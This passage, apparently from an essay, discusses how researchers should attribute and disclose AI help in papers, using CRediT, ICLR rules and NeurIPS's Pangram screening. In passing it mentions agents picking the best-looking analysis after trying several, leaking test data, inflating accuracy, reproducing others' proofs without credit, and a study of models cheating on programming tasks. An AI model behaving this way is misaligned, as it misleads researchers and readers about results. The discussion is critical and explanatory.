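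OpenAI drew on this advice but followed only part of it. It used its own repository, saying it was still exploring community-hosted alternatives, and Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the proofs came with their prompts. But 42% had a complete certificate in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof, so readers don't have to trust anyone's word that the steps in those proofs are right.

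A certificate can't show whose ideas a proof uses. OpenAI had also formalised the ten results from August in Lean, and its staff took responsibility for their correctness, but the complaints were about attribution. Steven Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, told Scientific American that the new bound on packing balls in high dimensions depended on an argument from his 2016 paper, which the model's proof presented as new. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* also describes a result in group theory whose key step combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to attribute these ideas properly in the paper, and blamed the company's publicity for ignoring them. Human authors are responsible for missing citations as well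 as errors, so taking responsibility for correctness is only part of an author's job.

Most researchers who use AI in mathematics do more than type one prompt. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, gives the example of a person who chooses a problem, guides a system through hundreds or thousands of prompts and selects the final argument. That person has a much better claim to have helped design the work than someone who pasted in a famous conjecture. Trombetti wants a public forum where mathematicians can examine, correct and attribute such results. The forum would need a more detailed record than a byline to attribute them.

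### How CRediT works

CRediT, the Contributor Role Taxonomy, is a standard list of 14 roles that a paper can assign to its contributors. It grew out of a 2012 workshop that Harvard University and the Wellcome Trust, a research funder, held on the shortcomings of author lists. In 2022 it became a formal American standard, ANSI/NISO Z39.104, under the National Information Standards Organization (NISO). The definitions below follow those in *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* (Solen, Willett and McNutt, 2026).

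| Role | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Conceptualization | Ideas; forming or developing the aims of the research |
| Data curation | Annotating, cleaning and maintaining data |
| Formal analysis | Applying statistical, mathematical or computational techniques to the data |
| Funding acquisition | Obtaining the money for the project |
| Investigation | Performing experiments or collecting data |
| Methodology | Developing or designing the methods; creating models |
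| Project administration | Managing and coordinating the work |
| Resources | Providing materials, samples, instruments or computing power |
| Software | Programming, implementing code and testing existing code |
| Supervision | Overseeing and leading the research, including mentoring |
| Validation | Verifying that results and other outputs can be reproduced |
| Visualization | Preparing the presentation of the work, especially figures that show data |
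| Writing – original draft | Preparing the first draft, including substantive translation |
| Writing – review & editing | Critical review, comments or revision |

People can have more than one CRediT role and can share roles. When they share one, the contribution statement can list each person's part as "lead", "equal" or "supporting". CRediT doesn't determine who is an author. For example, someone whose only role was funding acquisition can appear in the statement without meeting ICMJE's criteria for authorship.

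Solen and colleagues cite a count of about 850,000 papers published in 2024 that included CRediT roles, or 22.5% of those with full text in one large database. They asked 21 researchers in data visualization and human-computer interaction to describe who did what on a recent paper, first in their own words and then with CRediT. Some found the list useful as a reminder of work they might have forgotten. Others found it too detailed, too broad, or a poor fit for their field. CRediT has no role for designing an interface, so many participants listed that work under software or resources. The participants were mostly contacts of one author, so the results are weak evidence of how common each complaint is. Solen and colleagues recommend that researchers consider writing a contribution statement but that venues not require one.

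The roles should soon be easier to search. Crossref, which maintains the records behind most papers' permanent links, has so far had to reduce a person's contribution to a single role or leave it out. Price (2026), in *A Look at the “Story of Crossref’s Metadata Development”*, quotes Crossref's announcement in June that the next version of its format will support CRediT and several roles per person. At the time, Crossref had published the final specification but had not released the new version. With such records, a funder could find everyone credited with validation work in a field without opening the papers, but inflated claims would also spread further.

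### The roles that AI unsettles

Software is the most obvious case. The role's definition covers testing existing code as well as programming, so a person who wrote the specification and tested what the agent produced can reasonably take the role. Many readers will then assume that this person can program. Even Solen and colleagues' paper about contribution statements can leave this impression. In their own statement, written in prose, they credit two authors with developing prototype tools for describing contributions. They do mention elsewhere in the paper that both tools "made significant use of AI coding", but someone who reads only the statement won't learn this.

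Formal analysis involves choosing a technique as well as running it. An agent can try several analyses and report the one that gave the best result, and a person who sees only the finished table may not notice. Mo cites Luo and colleagues, who evaluated two automated research systems and found this kind of selection after the fact, along with test data that had leaked into training. Readers of the final papers could easily miss these faults, and detecting them required the logs and the code. It seems reasonable to credit formal analysis to whoever decided which analysis to use, provided they also looked at what the agent had tried.

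Validation matters more as agents do more of the work, but it is easy to exaggerate. If an agent reruns its own code and gets the same number, the code is repeatable, but the number may still be wrong. A person who rebuilds the experiment from the written description provides much stronger evidence. For proofs, a Lean certificate is a better check of the steps than any human reader, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended theorem. "Validation" covers all of these, so authors should say what they checked and how.

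If a model wrote the first draft, the simplest answer is that nobody takes the "original draft" role. People who rewrote the text take "review & editing" instead. They can still qualify as authors under ICMJE's criteria, which accept critical review in place of drafting. A researcher who gave the model a detailed outline, with every claim in order, has a case for sharing the "original draft" role, but a sentence about the outline is more useful to readers than the label.

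The three degrees don't help with any of this, because they compare people only with one another. Someone can be the lead on software because they wrote 20,000 lines of code or because no one else on the team looked at the agent's code. Adding degrees to a contribution statement makes it more informative only if it also describes what was left for people to do.

### A fifteenth role or a separate disclosure

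One way to record the use of AI would be to add a fifteenth role to CRediT, such as "AI assistance". Publishers already collect the other roles, so this one would need no new system and would reach databases along with the rest. Authors filling in the form at submission would also see the option and have to consider it. A paragraph in the acknowledgments is easier to forget and harder to search.

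The existing roles are kinds of work, whereas AI assistance is a way of doing almost any of them. If it had its own role, a paper in which a model corrected the punctuation and one in which an agent ran every experiment would get the same label. It is also unclear who would hold the role. Giving it to a person looks like credit for using a chatbot, and giving it to the model puts a system that can't be held responsible for anything in a list of people who can.

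A separate AI disclosure avoids these problems because it can cover the work task by task. ICMJE currently asks for something close to this, with AI help in writing reported in the acknowledgments and AI help with data collection, analysis or figures reported in the methods. But readers have to combine information from separate sections. They can learn from the contribution statement that Ravi did the software and from the methods section that an agent wrote the code, but they can't learn from either what Ravi did with that code.

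Mo's requirement to name a person for each AI contribution closes that gap, and a team can adopt it without waiting for a standard to change. People keep the 14 roles, and the disclosure names the person who checked each task the AI did. This seems better than adding a fifteenth role. It takes more of the authors' time, and some teams will find it uncomfortable, because if the code has a bug, readers can see who missed it. Readers also know whom to ask first, but the other authors remain accountable for the whole paper, so the blame doesn't all fall on one person.

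### A contribution statement for four people

Suppose four people write a paper on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. They want to know whether a language model internally represents that it is being tested, so they train probes to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. Probes are small classifiers that take the model's internal activity as input.

Ana, a doctoral student, thinks of the question and designs the main comparison. Ravi, a postdoctoral researcher, writes a specification, and an agent uses it to write all the code, run the experiments and draft the methods and results. Mei, a research engineer, rebuilds the main experiment from the written description without looking at the agent's code. Her probe is right 81% of the time, while the agent's was right 94%. She traces the difference to near-identical prompts that the agent had put in both the training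 and test data. Jonas, the supervisor, obtains the computing time. He also points out that the probe might only be detecting how test prompts are formatted, and proposes a control experiment to find out.

All four can be authors if they review the draft, approve it and accept accountability. The computing time wouldn't qualify Jonas, but the control experiment is a contribution to the design. Mei qualifies because her check changed the main result.

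This is a weak statement:

> Conceptualization: Ana, Jonas. Methodology: Ana, Ravi, Jonas. Software: Ravi. Validation: Mei, Ravi. Resources: Jonas. Writing – original draft: Ana. Writing – review & editing: all authors. The authors used AI tools to help with coding and writing.

Every entry is defensible, and a reader would still get the wrong idea. Ravi seems to have programmed the experiments with some help, and Mei's part could have been an afternoon of rerunning scripts. An informative statement takes about 150 words:

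> Ana proposed the question, designed the main comparison and wrote the introduction and discussion. Jonas proposed the control for prompt formatting, obtained the computing time and revised the full draft. An agent (name and version in the methods) wrote all the code from Ravi's specification, ran the experiments and drafted the methods and results, which Ana and Ravi rewrote. Ravi read the code for the probes, the data splits and the control experiment. Nobody read the plotting code, but Ravi compared each figure with the saved results. Mei rebuilt the main experiment, but not the control experiment, without seeing the agent's code. She found duplicate prompts that had raised accuracy from 81% to 94%, and the paper reports the corrected 81%. Questions about the code should go to Ravi, and questions about the replication to Mei. All authors approved the final version and are accountable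 for the whole paper.

If the journal's form accepts only CRediT labels, the team can add each person's degree of contribution (Mei as lead on validation, Ravi as supporting) and put the prose description in the paper.

Mei gains the most from the longer version, since "validation" alone doesn't show that she corrected the main finding. Ravi no longer looks like the programmer, but he gets credit for the specification and for reading the code. An employer considering him would know to ask how he reviewed the data splits and why he missed the duplicates. A reader who doubts the control experiment can see that only one person checked it, by reading the code.

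This statement will be much easier to write if the team takes notes as they go. By the day of submission, Ravi may not remember which files he read and which he only skimmed.

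## Describe what the AI did

An AI disclosure is a statement of which research tasks the authors did with AI tools and how they checked the output. Many disclosures, such as "We used an LLM for assistance", are too general to be useful. A useful disclosure lists each task and what people did with the output.

### ICLR's two lists

For its 2027 conference, ICLR requires authors to disclose AI help with 12 tasks and recommends disclosing it with 16 more. The table sorts these tasks by stage of research.

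| | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas and theory | Proposing or refining hypotheses; developing theoretical models; formulating mathematical claims; supplying critical steps of a proof; helping to write proofs | Finding topics or gaps; brainstorming |
| Design | Designing methods or experiments, or giving feedback on them | Suggesting experimental parameters; writing survey or interview questions |
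| Data and code | Generating synthetic data; cleaning data; implementing methods | Creating or editing software code; creating artifacts; transcribing recordings |
| Analysis | Qualitative analysis; interpreting results | Creating or modifying figures |
| Literature and writing | Translation | Searching for information; identifying and summarising literature; drafting; editing; suggesting a structure or title; formatting references |

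The disclosure goes in its own section, which doesn't count towards the page limit. ICLR supplies a sample text that authors may adapt. They list which required tasks they used AI for, which they did without it, and which don't apply to the paper. Then they state that they have reviewed all AI-assisted work, explain how, and take responsibility for the result. Listing the tasks done without AI is a good idea because an author who wants to hide AI use then has to write a false sentence, whereas in a free-form statement they could leave it out.

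ICLR's lists of required and recommended disclosures are ambiguous about code. Authors must disclose AI help to "implement methods", but ICLR only recommends disclosing help to "create or edit software code". In machine learning, people implement a method by writing code. ICLR may mean to require disclosure for code that carries out the method under study and not for a script that draws a graph, but it doesn't define either phrase. An author whose agent wrote the training code could honestly put it on either list. Ideas pose a similar problem, since brainstorming can easily end in a hypothesis. A cautious author would disclose any AI output that could change the paper's conclusions if it were wrong.

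Researchers are also divided about code. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, asked 109 computer scientists how necessary disclosure is for 21 tasks, on a scale from 1 (unnecessary) to 5 (always necessary). Code scored 2.96, close to the average for all tasks, while generating synthetic data scored 4.02. Ratings rose by 0.49 on average if the AI did most of the work under loose supervision, and fell by 0.44 if the author did most of it and checked the output closely. With the average increase, code from a loosely supervised agent would score about 3.45, just under the 3.5 at which Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest making disclosure compulsory. The respondents were volunteers, so they may care more about disclosure than most researchers do.

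Mohapatra and Pruthi propose a template almost identical to ICLR's, based on the details that over half of their respondents expected to see. Among all respondents, 71% wanted the authors to take responsibility and 62% wanted a description of human oversight. Fewer than half wanted the name of the model, but authors should still give the name and version to help people trace faults.

Authors can use a template without writing about their own paper. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same three-paragraph statement, word for word, in 95 submissions to ICLR 2026, and shared authors did not explain the repetition. In it, the authors claimed to have used a model only to polish their writing. Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, flagged the statement as AI-generated. The most informative part of ICLR's sample text is probably the explanation of how the authors reviewed the AI's work, since a generic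 answer is easiest to notice there.

For a paper with light AI use, a few sentences are enough. In their own disclosure, Mohapatra and Pruthi say they used Claude Code, a coding agent, only to make their program for extracting disclosures run in parallel. They state that they verified all the generated code by hand, and they list three tasks for which they used no AI. They also used a Google model to classify thousands of disclosures, but they describe this in the methods, along with a test of the model against human annotators. It belongs there because they used the model to take measurements, and readers need to know how accurate it was.

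### Grading each stage of the work

Tian and Narayanan designed a more detailed scheme for results in information theory. It has separate grades for the question, the solution, the checking of the reasoning, the checking of any computations and the written explanation.

| Stage | Grades |
|---|---|
| Problem formulation | **F-0:** a person gives the AI a specific problem to solve. **F-1:** a person supplies a field, an aim or a first question, and the AI proposes a subproblem or reformulation that changes the direction of the research. **F-2:** with only broad guidance about the field, the AI identifies the question and explains why it is new and important before anyone selects it. |
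| Solution | **S-0:** a person prompts the model directly, with brief follow-ups at most. **S-1:** people and the AI repeatedly exchange ideas, objections and corrections. **S-2:** the AI works in an automatic loop, for example with tools, scoring programs or other agents. |
| Checking the reasoning | **A-0:** neither human experts nor a proof assistant such as Lean has checked all the essential reasoning. **A-1:** the authors or their collaborators have checked or reconstructed all of it. **A-2:** a qualified expert who took no part in producing the proof has checked it. **A-3:** a proof assistant has checked it. |
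| Checking computations | **N-0:** the result does not depend on any computation. **N-1:** ordinary numerical evidence, such as simulations or plots, supports the result. **N-2:** a rigorous certificate, such as an exact calculation or an exhaustive search, establishes a precise finite claim. **N-3:** someone has reproduced the certificate independently, or a proof assistant has verified it and its link to the theorem. |
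| Exposition | **T-0:** the AI produced the final text, with human direction, feedback or a brief review. **T-1:** much of the text came from the AI, and the authors revised it. **T-2:** people wrote the final text or substantially reorganised it. |

One of Tian and Narayanan's case studies shows why reasoning and computation need separate grades. Papailiopoulos used several coding agents to estimate the capacity of the binary deletion channel, a communication channel that randomly loses bits, to within one hundredth of a bit. He posed the question and steered the project, while the agents developed the arguments, ran numerical checks, reviewed one another's proofs and drafted the paper. The proof reduces the theorem to a finite set of calculations and carries them out. The calculations get N-2 because code for exact checks supports them. But Papailiopoulos wrote that he did not fully understand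 the proof, so Tian and Narayanan infer A-0 for the reasoning. They treat the theorem as provisional, because an exact calculation proves nothing about the channel if the reduction is wrong. Reporting only that the results were verified by computer would therefore have misled most readers, even though it was true.

In another paper, the part with less human input is better verified than the part with more. Mahdavifar and Beirami proved the Courtade–Kumar conjecture, which says that if you can keep only one bit of information about a random string, no bit you could keep predicts a noisy copy of the string better than one of the string's own bits. AI systems produced the proof under the authors' high-level direction, and Lean has checked it, so its reasoning gets A-3. In the section on summaries of several bits, the authors chose the constructions and interpreted the evidence themselves. Tian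 and Narayanan could not grade the reasoning there, because the public description doesn't establish who checked it.

Such gaps are common. Of the 24 results in the comparison, Tian and Narayanan could not determine how the authors had worked with the AI for 11, or who had checked the reasoning for nine. In several of these, the authors accept responsibility for the paper without saying that they checked the argument. Vincent Tan states in two papers that he independently verified every mathematical statement and proof in the final version. Readers learn much more from this than from a general acceptance of responsibility, and it takes no longer to write.

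Every result in the comparison gets F-0, so that grade doesn't yet distinguish between papers. Authors might also hesitate to admit that a model chose their question. Tian and Narayanan's disclosure of their own AI use is less informative than their scheme. They say that they directed the process and revised the text, and that AI systems helped find literature, propose classifications and write drafts. They don't name the systems, and readers can't tell whether a person compared every classification with the original paper.

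### Other ways to classify AI use

*GAIDeT (Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy)* (Suchikova, Tsybuliak and colleagues, 2025) offers a declaration that is quicker to fill in. Authors use a web form, the *GAIDeT Declaration Generator*, to record who delegated the tasks, which model and version they used, and which tasks they delegated from eight groups, such as methodology, software development and literature review. The form has no separate field for how anyone checked the output, although authors can add comments. A sample declaration in Future Campus' *Research integrity demands an AI taxonomy* describes the checking as "under full human oversight", a phrase an author could use whether they rebuilt an analysis or glanced at it. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) describes a similar form, which generates the statement from authors' answers to a series of questions.

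*A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) proposes grading text in units as small as a paragraph. The core grades describe how heavily someone edited the text, how they generated it and how they reviewed it. Authors can add grades for why they used AI, who controlled the process and what records exist. The grades distinguish a paragraph that a model wrote and an expert checked from one that a person wrote and nobody checked. But each extra grade requires more decisions, and Xexéo warns of fatigue and false precision. Because the scheme covers only writing, an author could also grade every paragraph without mentioning that an agent had run the experiments.

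Google DeepMind's scheme for mathematics has two scales, which Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) use in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* to grade results from an agent called Aletheia. The first scale is for autonomy, graded H (primarily human), C (collaboration in which both sides were essential) or A (essentially autonomous). The second is for mathematical significance, from 0 (negligible novelty) to 4 (a landmark breakthrough). They grade a paper that calculates certain constants in arithmetic geometry as A2, because Aletheia produced all the mathematics and the result seemed publishable, though people posed the questions and wrote the paper.

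Feng and colleagues also publish a "human-AI interaction card" for some papers, which lists the main exchanges in order. On one card, a person asks for an inequality about networks and a model proves it. The person then asks for a harder extension, and Aletheia returns an outline with the crucial ideas. People work out the details and find simpler proofs for some parts. The card shows that the AI supplied the strategy and people supplied the rigour, which a C would not show. A card works for three exchanges, but 20 hours of experiments run by an agent would need a summary. Feng and colleagues accept that their format won't suit every project.

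| Scheme | What authors report | How they report checking | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | Tasks done with and without AI | In their own words | Machine learning papers |
| Tian and Narayanan | The AI's part in the question, solution and exposition | Separate grades for reasoning and computation | Mathematical results |
| GAIDeT | Delegated tasks, the tool, and who delegated them | In optional comments | A quick declaration in any field |
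| Xexéo | How they edited and generated each piece of text | A grade from no review to independent validation | Writing |
| Feng and colleagues | Autonomy, significance and the main exchanges | No grade | Mathematics with few exchanges |

Authors who use any of these codes should also write out what the codes mean, because similar codes can mean different things. Feng and colleagues use A2 for a publishable, essentially autonomous result, while Tian and Narayanan use A-2 for a check by an independent expert.

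Single scales of autonomy are even easier to misread. On the scale of Zimmer and colleagues, an agent that carries out a researcher's plan by itself works at the highest level, Level 4. The same project could be Level 2 in *AutoResearch AI* (2026), which calls that level "Human-Verified, AI-Executed". In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a Level 4 system also formulates its own smaller questions within a broad field. A single level can also hide a lot of variation within one project. The developers of a language model graded their own use of AI in *ZGCM-1* (2026) and found that the AI ran experiments with high autonomy but never got beyond the middle of their scale in designing the model's architecture. They concluded that a level should describe a task and not a whole workflow.

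### Who had the idea and who checked it

Authors can easily blur the difference between coming up with an idea and verifying it, because both make a result look like their own work. "We verified all AI-generated code" is a statement about quality, but a reader may take it to mean that the authors could have written the code. Similarly, checking a model's lemma doesn't make it the authors' idea. As Tian and Narayanan point out, authors who rely on an unchecked lemma from a model have not verified the theorem, even if they wrote almost everything in the paper. A disclosure should therefore mention a model's lemma prominently if it removed the main obstacle, even if the lemma is short.

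Feng and colleagues consider the case in which a conversation with a model leads a mathematician to the key idea, although the model never states it. They would grade the work H, primarily human, even if it might not have happened without the AI. This seems a fair description of who did the mathematics. But authors often thank colleagues for helpful conversations, and a sentence about the conversation with the model would help readers who want to know how the author gets ideas.

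The model's idea may also be someone else's. Feng and colleagues warn that a model can reproduce work from its training data without attribution, which they call "subconscious plagiarism". When they tried Aletheia on 700 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős that a website listed as open, it correctly answered 13 as intended. It seemed to have found four of those solutions by itself, but people had already published them. For another five, it had found the published solution. Complaints about attribution also followed OpenAI's August results. When a model supplies an important idea, the authors should search for earlier versions and describe the search. ICLR offers a sample sentence about checking AI-generated ideas for plagiarism through a literature survey.

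### One experiment, described twice

Some authors already write detailed disclosures. In *Selecting and Composing Agent Design Patterns*, Huang, Ru and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's Codex helped to design their experiments, write the code, interpret the results and draft much of the text. They admit they did not consistently record the model versions, and they warn that "AI review is not independent human adjudication". Elsewhere they say that coauthors still need to review the code, including the code that audits the results. A reader who plans to build on the experiments would want to know this, though it is uncomfortable to publish. The disclosure is less specific about which parts people did check.

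The doctoral student from the earlier example, who studied whether models give any warning before they cheat on programming tasks, could disclose both what she checked and what she didn't. Suppose that her agent had also suggested the sixth experiment. Her first attempt at a disclosure is short:

> We used an LLM for assistance.

A full version takes about 200 words:

> I thought of the question and designed experiments 1 to 5 without AI. An agent suggested experiment 6. I searched for earlier studies with the same design and found none. The agent (name, exact version and dates of use in Appendix A) wrote all 2,400 lines of code from my two-page plan (Appendix B) and ran all six experiments. The paper reports 18 of its 41 runs, and Appendix C lists the others with the reason for leaving each one out. I read the code that decides whether a model has cheated, which every experiment uses, and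 I reran experiments 1 and 2. I did not rerun experiments 3 to 6 or read the code that only they use. The agent drafted the results section and suggested the explanation for the result of experiment 4. I rewrote the section and compared every number with the saved output. I wrote the other sections, using AI only to correct grammar. I am responsible for the whole paper, including the parts I did not check.

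A reader now knows that experiments 1 and 2 deserve more confidence than the rest. The bug in the fifth experiment would still be there, since comparing the numbers with the saved output can't reveal an error in the code that produced them. But nobody would have thought she had checked that code. If she writes the disclosure a week before the deadline, writing the sentence about experiments 3 to 6 may also prompt her to go back and read the code.

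The number of runs matters because reporting only the 18 best would make the results look stronger than they are. For ICLR, she would also state which of the other required tasks she did without AI and which do not apply.

Tian and Narayanan's grades would capture only some of this. Computation grades above N-1 require a rigorous certificate, so almost any machine learning experiment would get N-1, whether nobody had checked it or another team had rebuilt it from scratch. In an experimental paper, it is more useful to say whether anyone read the code, reran it or rebuilt it independently.

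### Why a percentage is misleading

A committee with 200 papers to consider can't read 200 appendices. A percentage would be much shorter, and "30% AI" looks easy to compare across applicants.

Tian and Narayanan argue that a figure like 30% depends on what the author measures. Suppose the student worked for 120 hours and the agent ran for 30. The AI's share is 20% of the time and 100% of the lines of code. Its share of the text might be 15% if the results section counts as the agent's, or close to zero if the student's rewrite makes it hers. The agent suggested one of the six experiments, so its share of the design is about 17%, though it would be higher if that experiment drew most of the paper's citations. An author who has to give a single number can pick whichever looks best.

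The contributions also depend on one another. Tian and Narayanan give the example of a human reduction that makes an AI lemma possible, and the lemma makes the rest of a human proof possible. The theorem needs all three, so one could argue that each deserves 100% of the credit. In the student's case, neither her plan nor the agent's code would have produced results alone.

Percentages of something specific are fine. "An agent wrote all the code, and I read 40% of it" is useful because both figures have a clear meaning and a reader can see that the researcher didn't read the other 60%.

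### What a full disclosure leaves out

Even from the long version, a reader can learn little about how well the student directed the agent. One student might notice halfway through that the agent is counting crashed programs as cheating, and have it start again. Another might accept the agent's first attempt, which happens to be right. Their disclosures could be identical, down to the number of runs, but only the first student has shown a skill that a research group would pay for, though the second may have it too.

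The grades have the same limitation. Tian and Narayanan note that a direct prompt, graded S-0, can follow substantial human work on making the question precise. It can also be a famous conjecture that someone pasted in. A grade of S-1 means that people and the AI exchanged ideas, but it doesn't show whether the people's objections were any good.

Choosing a suitable problem is another skill that hardly appears in a disclosure. Feng and colleagues wrote in February that successes were rare and that finding them might take a good sense of what the AI could do. The interaction card for the paper on arithmetic geometry contains three requests for closely related calculations, and the AI answered all three correctly. The people who wrote these short requests had worked on the subject long enough to know which constants were missing. The paper also grew out of a wider effort in which the AI made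 no progress by itself on most problems.

A disclosure is also poor evidence of understanding. A model can help an author write a clear explanation, and as Tian and Narayanan observe, the clarity of the text doesn't show how well the author understands the argument. Readers also can't confirm from the disclosure alone that it is true. GAIDeT's creators concede in *GAIDeT*, a Leiden Madtrics blog post, that their taxonomy cannot guarantee verification and that they made it to help honest researchers, not to catch anyone. If the student says she read the code for detecting cheating, readers have to take her word for it unless she kept some record of doing so.

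## Keep evidence of how the work was done

A process record is anything that shows how work was done, such as a document's version history, the log of an agent's session or the saved changes in a code repository. The doctoral student who says she read the code for detecting cheating would need one to back up her claim. In June 2026, a conference requested this kind of proof for 123 papers.

One reason is that the time it took to write papers used to limit how many a researcher could produce. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that arXiv, the server where most machine learning researchers post papers before peer review, used to restrict people who submitted far more papers than one person could plausibly write. AI has made it hard to tell how many that is. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. In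 October it began limiting each author to two new papers a month, but it still received 42,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

### The NeurIPS position paper case

The chairs of the NeurIPS 2026 position paper track ran all 969 submissions through the AI detector Pangram to enforce the rule that people must write the text. On 2 June, NeurIPS announced that it would reject 178 papers and demand that authors provide evidence for another 123.

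Pangram splits a document into windows, by default 250 to 350 words long. It estimates the probability that each window contains AI-generated text and flags the window if that probability is above 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of its windows that Pangram flags. A paper can score 100% even if a model didn't write every word, because Pangram can flag a window when a model wrote only part of it.

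With the default windows, 273 papers (28%) scored 100%, compared with 8% of the track's papers a year earlier. As a control, the chairs tested 159 papers from FAccT 2022, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing held before ChatGPT came out. None scored 50% or higher.

The chairs worried that a few AI-written sentences could get a long window flagged, so they tried shorter windows on ten position papers that ChatGPT had written. The average score fell from 100% to 91% with windows of about 100 words, and to 62% with windows of about 50 words. Seven of the ten papers still scored at least 90% with the 100-word windows, and none did with the 50-word windows. The chairs chose 100 words, accepting that they would miss some AI-written papers so they could locate AI text more precisely. The share of real submissions scoring at least 90% dropped from 43% to 13%.

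They then set four thresholds:

| Pangram score | Other condition | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | 77 | Rejection, normally with no appeal |
| 80% or more | An author had submitted several solo papers, at least one with a score this high, or had another paper rejected | 79 | Rejection, normally with no appeal |
| 50% or more | The authors said they had not used AI, or made no statement | 22 | Rejection, normally with no appeal |
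| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Rejection unless the authors could show that they had complied |

If 13% of submissions scored at least 90%, the first row should have about 123 papers instead of 77. The chairs may have counted the rest in the second and third rows, but they don't explain the difference.

The second row is the hardest to defend. Two papers could both score 85%, yet one group of authors would get no chance to respond because one of them had a different paper rejected. A coauthor's record is a fair reason to look at a paper more closely, but it seems a poor reason to refuse to hear from the whole group.

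The authors of the 123 papers had until 15 June to send a link to an online copy with its version history. They had to identify three points in it:

- a "pre-AI" checkpoint, which showed that they had developed the substance of the paper without AI
- a "post-AI" checkpoint, immediately after the most substantial AI edits
- the paper as submitted.

They also had to show that the AI edits added no substance and that people had checked the text afterwards. The chairs said they would consider other evidence if authors gave a good reason for it.

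This gave authors 13 days to produce a record that the track's rule had never required them to keep. Someone who wrote the paper on a laptop and kept saving over the same file would have had nothing to send, even if they had followed the rule carefully. The chairs answered that the research community shouldn't bear the burden of telling responsible heavy users of AI from irresponsible ones, so heavy users should document what they do. That is reasonable for future years, and the chairs expect this kind of audit trail to become the default.

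NeurIPS does not appear to have published how many of the 123 papers survived, and its June newsletter (NeurIPS, 2026) only repeats the original figures. This is a pity, because the appeals were probably the best test so far of a detector's accuracy on real authors' papers. If most authors produced convincing histories, the 80% threshold was too low.

### How often Pangram is wrong

Pangram is a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories such as human-written and AI-written. In the company's own account, *How does Pangram work?*, Aerts (2026) compares this to identifying an author from the many small decisions behind each sentence. Chatbots learn in training to write clear, helpful prose, and the resulting habits are hard to hide. According to *Interpreting Pangram* (Ronacher, 2026), the company trains the classifier on human texts, texts that a model wrote on the same topics,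 and human texts that a model partly edited, so that it learns to recognise mixtures. The company claims that Pangram wrongly flags 0.0041% of human texts as AI-written and misses 0.34% of AI texts.

Independent tests support the claim that Pangram rarely flags purely human writing. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared four detectors and found that only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% or less and still detect AI text accurately. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) tested 5,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT with the version of Pangram that NeurIPS used. It flagged one, though with a sample of that size the true false positive rate could be as high as 0.11%.

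The NeurIPS chairs cite a false positive rate below 0.1%. At that rate, Pangram would have wrongly flagged about one of the 969 submissions if people had written them all without AI. The rate at NeurIPS could have been somewhat higher, because the submissions were position papers, unlike the abstracts, which a journal had edited. But it is very unlikely that people wrote more than a handful of the 178 papers without AI.

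The track allowed some AI use, though, so it matters more how often Pangram flags people who stayed within the rule. The chairs took a 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT 2022 papers and had GPT-5.5 edit them in various ways. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden uses but none of the permitted edits, such as proofreading and light copy-editing. When the model completed a passage that a person had begun, Pangram never flagged it if the model wrote 20% or less of it.

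Ten passages are too few to establish a low error rate. If Pangram wrongly flags a proportion *p* of such passages, the chance of seeing no errors in ten is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which is still 5% when *p* is 0.26. The result is therefore compatible with a true error rate of up to about 26%. Testing 300 different passages and finding no errors would have lowered that limit to about 1%, and the chairs could have run that test cheaply.

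The error rate for whole papers is probably much lower than 26%. A 6,000-word paper has about 60 windows, and Pangram would have to flag at least 48 of them for a score of 80%. Scattered mistakes would almost never add up to that many. But an author who translates a whole paper with a model, or has it edit every paragraph in the same way, could get the same wrong result in nearly every window. Ronacher says that people who use a model as a writing assistant have probably seen Pangram label their posts 100% AI when they don't feel that the posts are. Some of them may underestimate how much the model changed, but his experience is a reason not to rely much on the ten passages.

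When few people break a rule, even a detector with a low error rate can flag more innocent people than guilty ones. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 authors break the rule, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. It flags 18 people who broke the rule and 49 who didn't. If it wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others, it flags about one innocent author instead of 49. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, argue that a venue should therefore decide, before it looks at any cases, how many false accusations it will tolerate. It should also measure the rate of false accusations among people whose AI use complies with its own rule. At NeurIPS, rule-breaking seems to have been common, which makes a flag more likely to be correct than in this example.

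Pangram much more often makes the opposite mistake of labelling AI text as human. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 versions of language models rewrite abstracts by reducing them to key points and expanding these into a paragraph. Pangram labelled 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites as fully human, but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a newer model from Meta. A detector the researchers trained only on Meta's earlier models caught 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, while one they trained on Muse-Glimmer caught 97.4%. Two authors could break the same rule in the same way and get different results from a detector because they used different models.

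Pangram retired the tested version on 30 September 2026, so these rates may not hold for its successor. According to Chicago Booth's summary of the 2025 audit, Jabarian and Imas recommend regular retesting because detectors, models and tools for disguising AI text keep changing. A venue that relies on an old audit may not know how its detector handles newer models.

### What a detector can't measure

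An AI-text detector measures the style of the prose, which doesn't show who thought of the question, who ran the experiments or who noticed that a result was wrong.

If a researcher has an agent choose a question, run the experiments and interpret the results, but writes the paper themselves, a perfect AI-text detector would give the paper a score of 0%. Another researcher might spend a year on experiments and have a model turn 20 pages of notes into a draft. That paper might score 100%, although its author did far more of the research. The scores are relevant evidence for applying a rule about who writes the text, but they could mislead people who are deciding whether someone deserves credit or a job.

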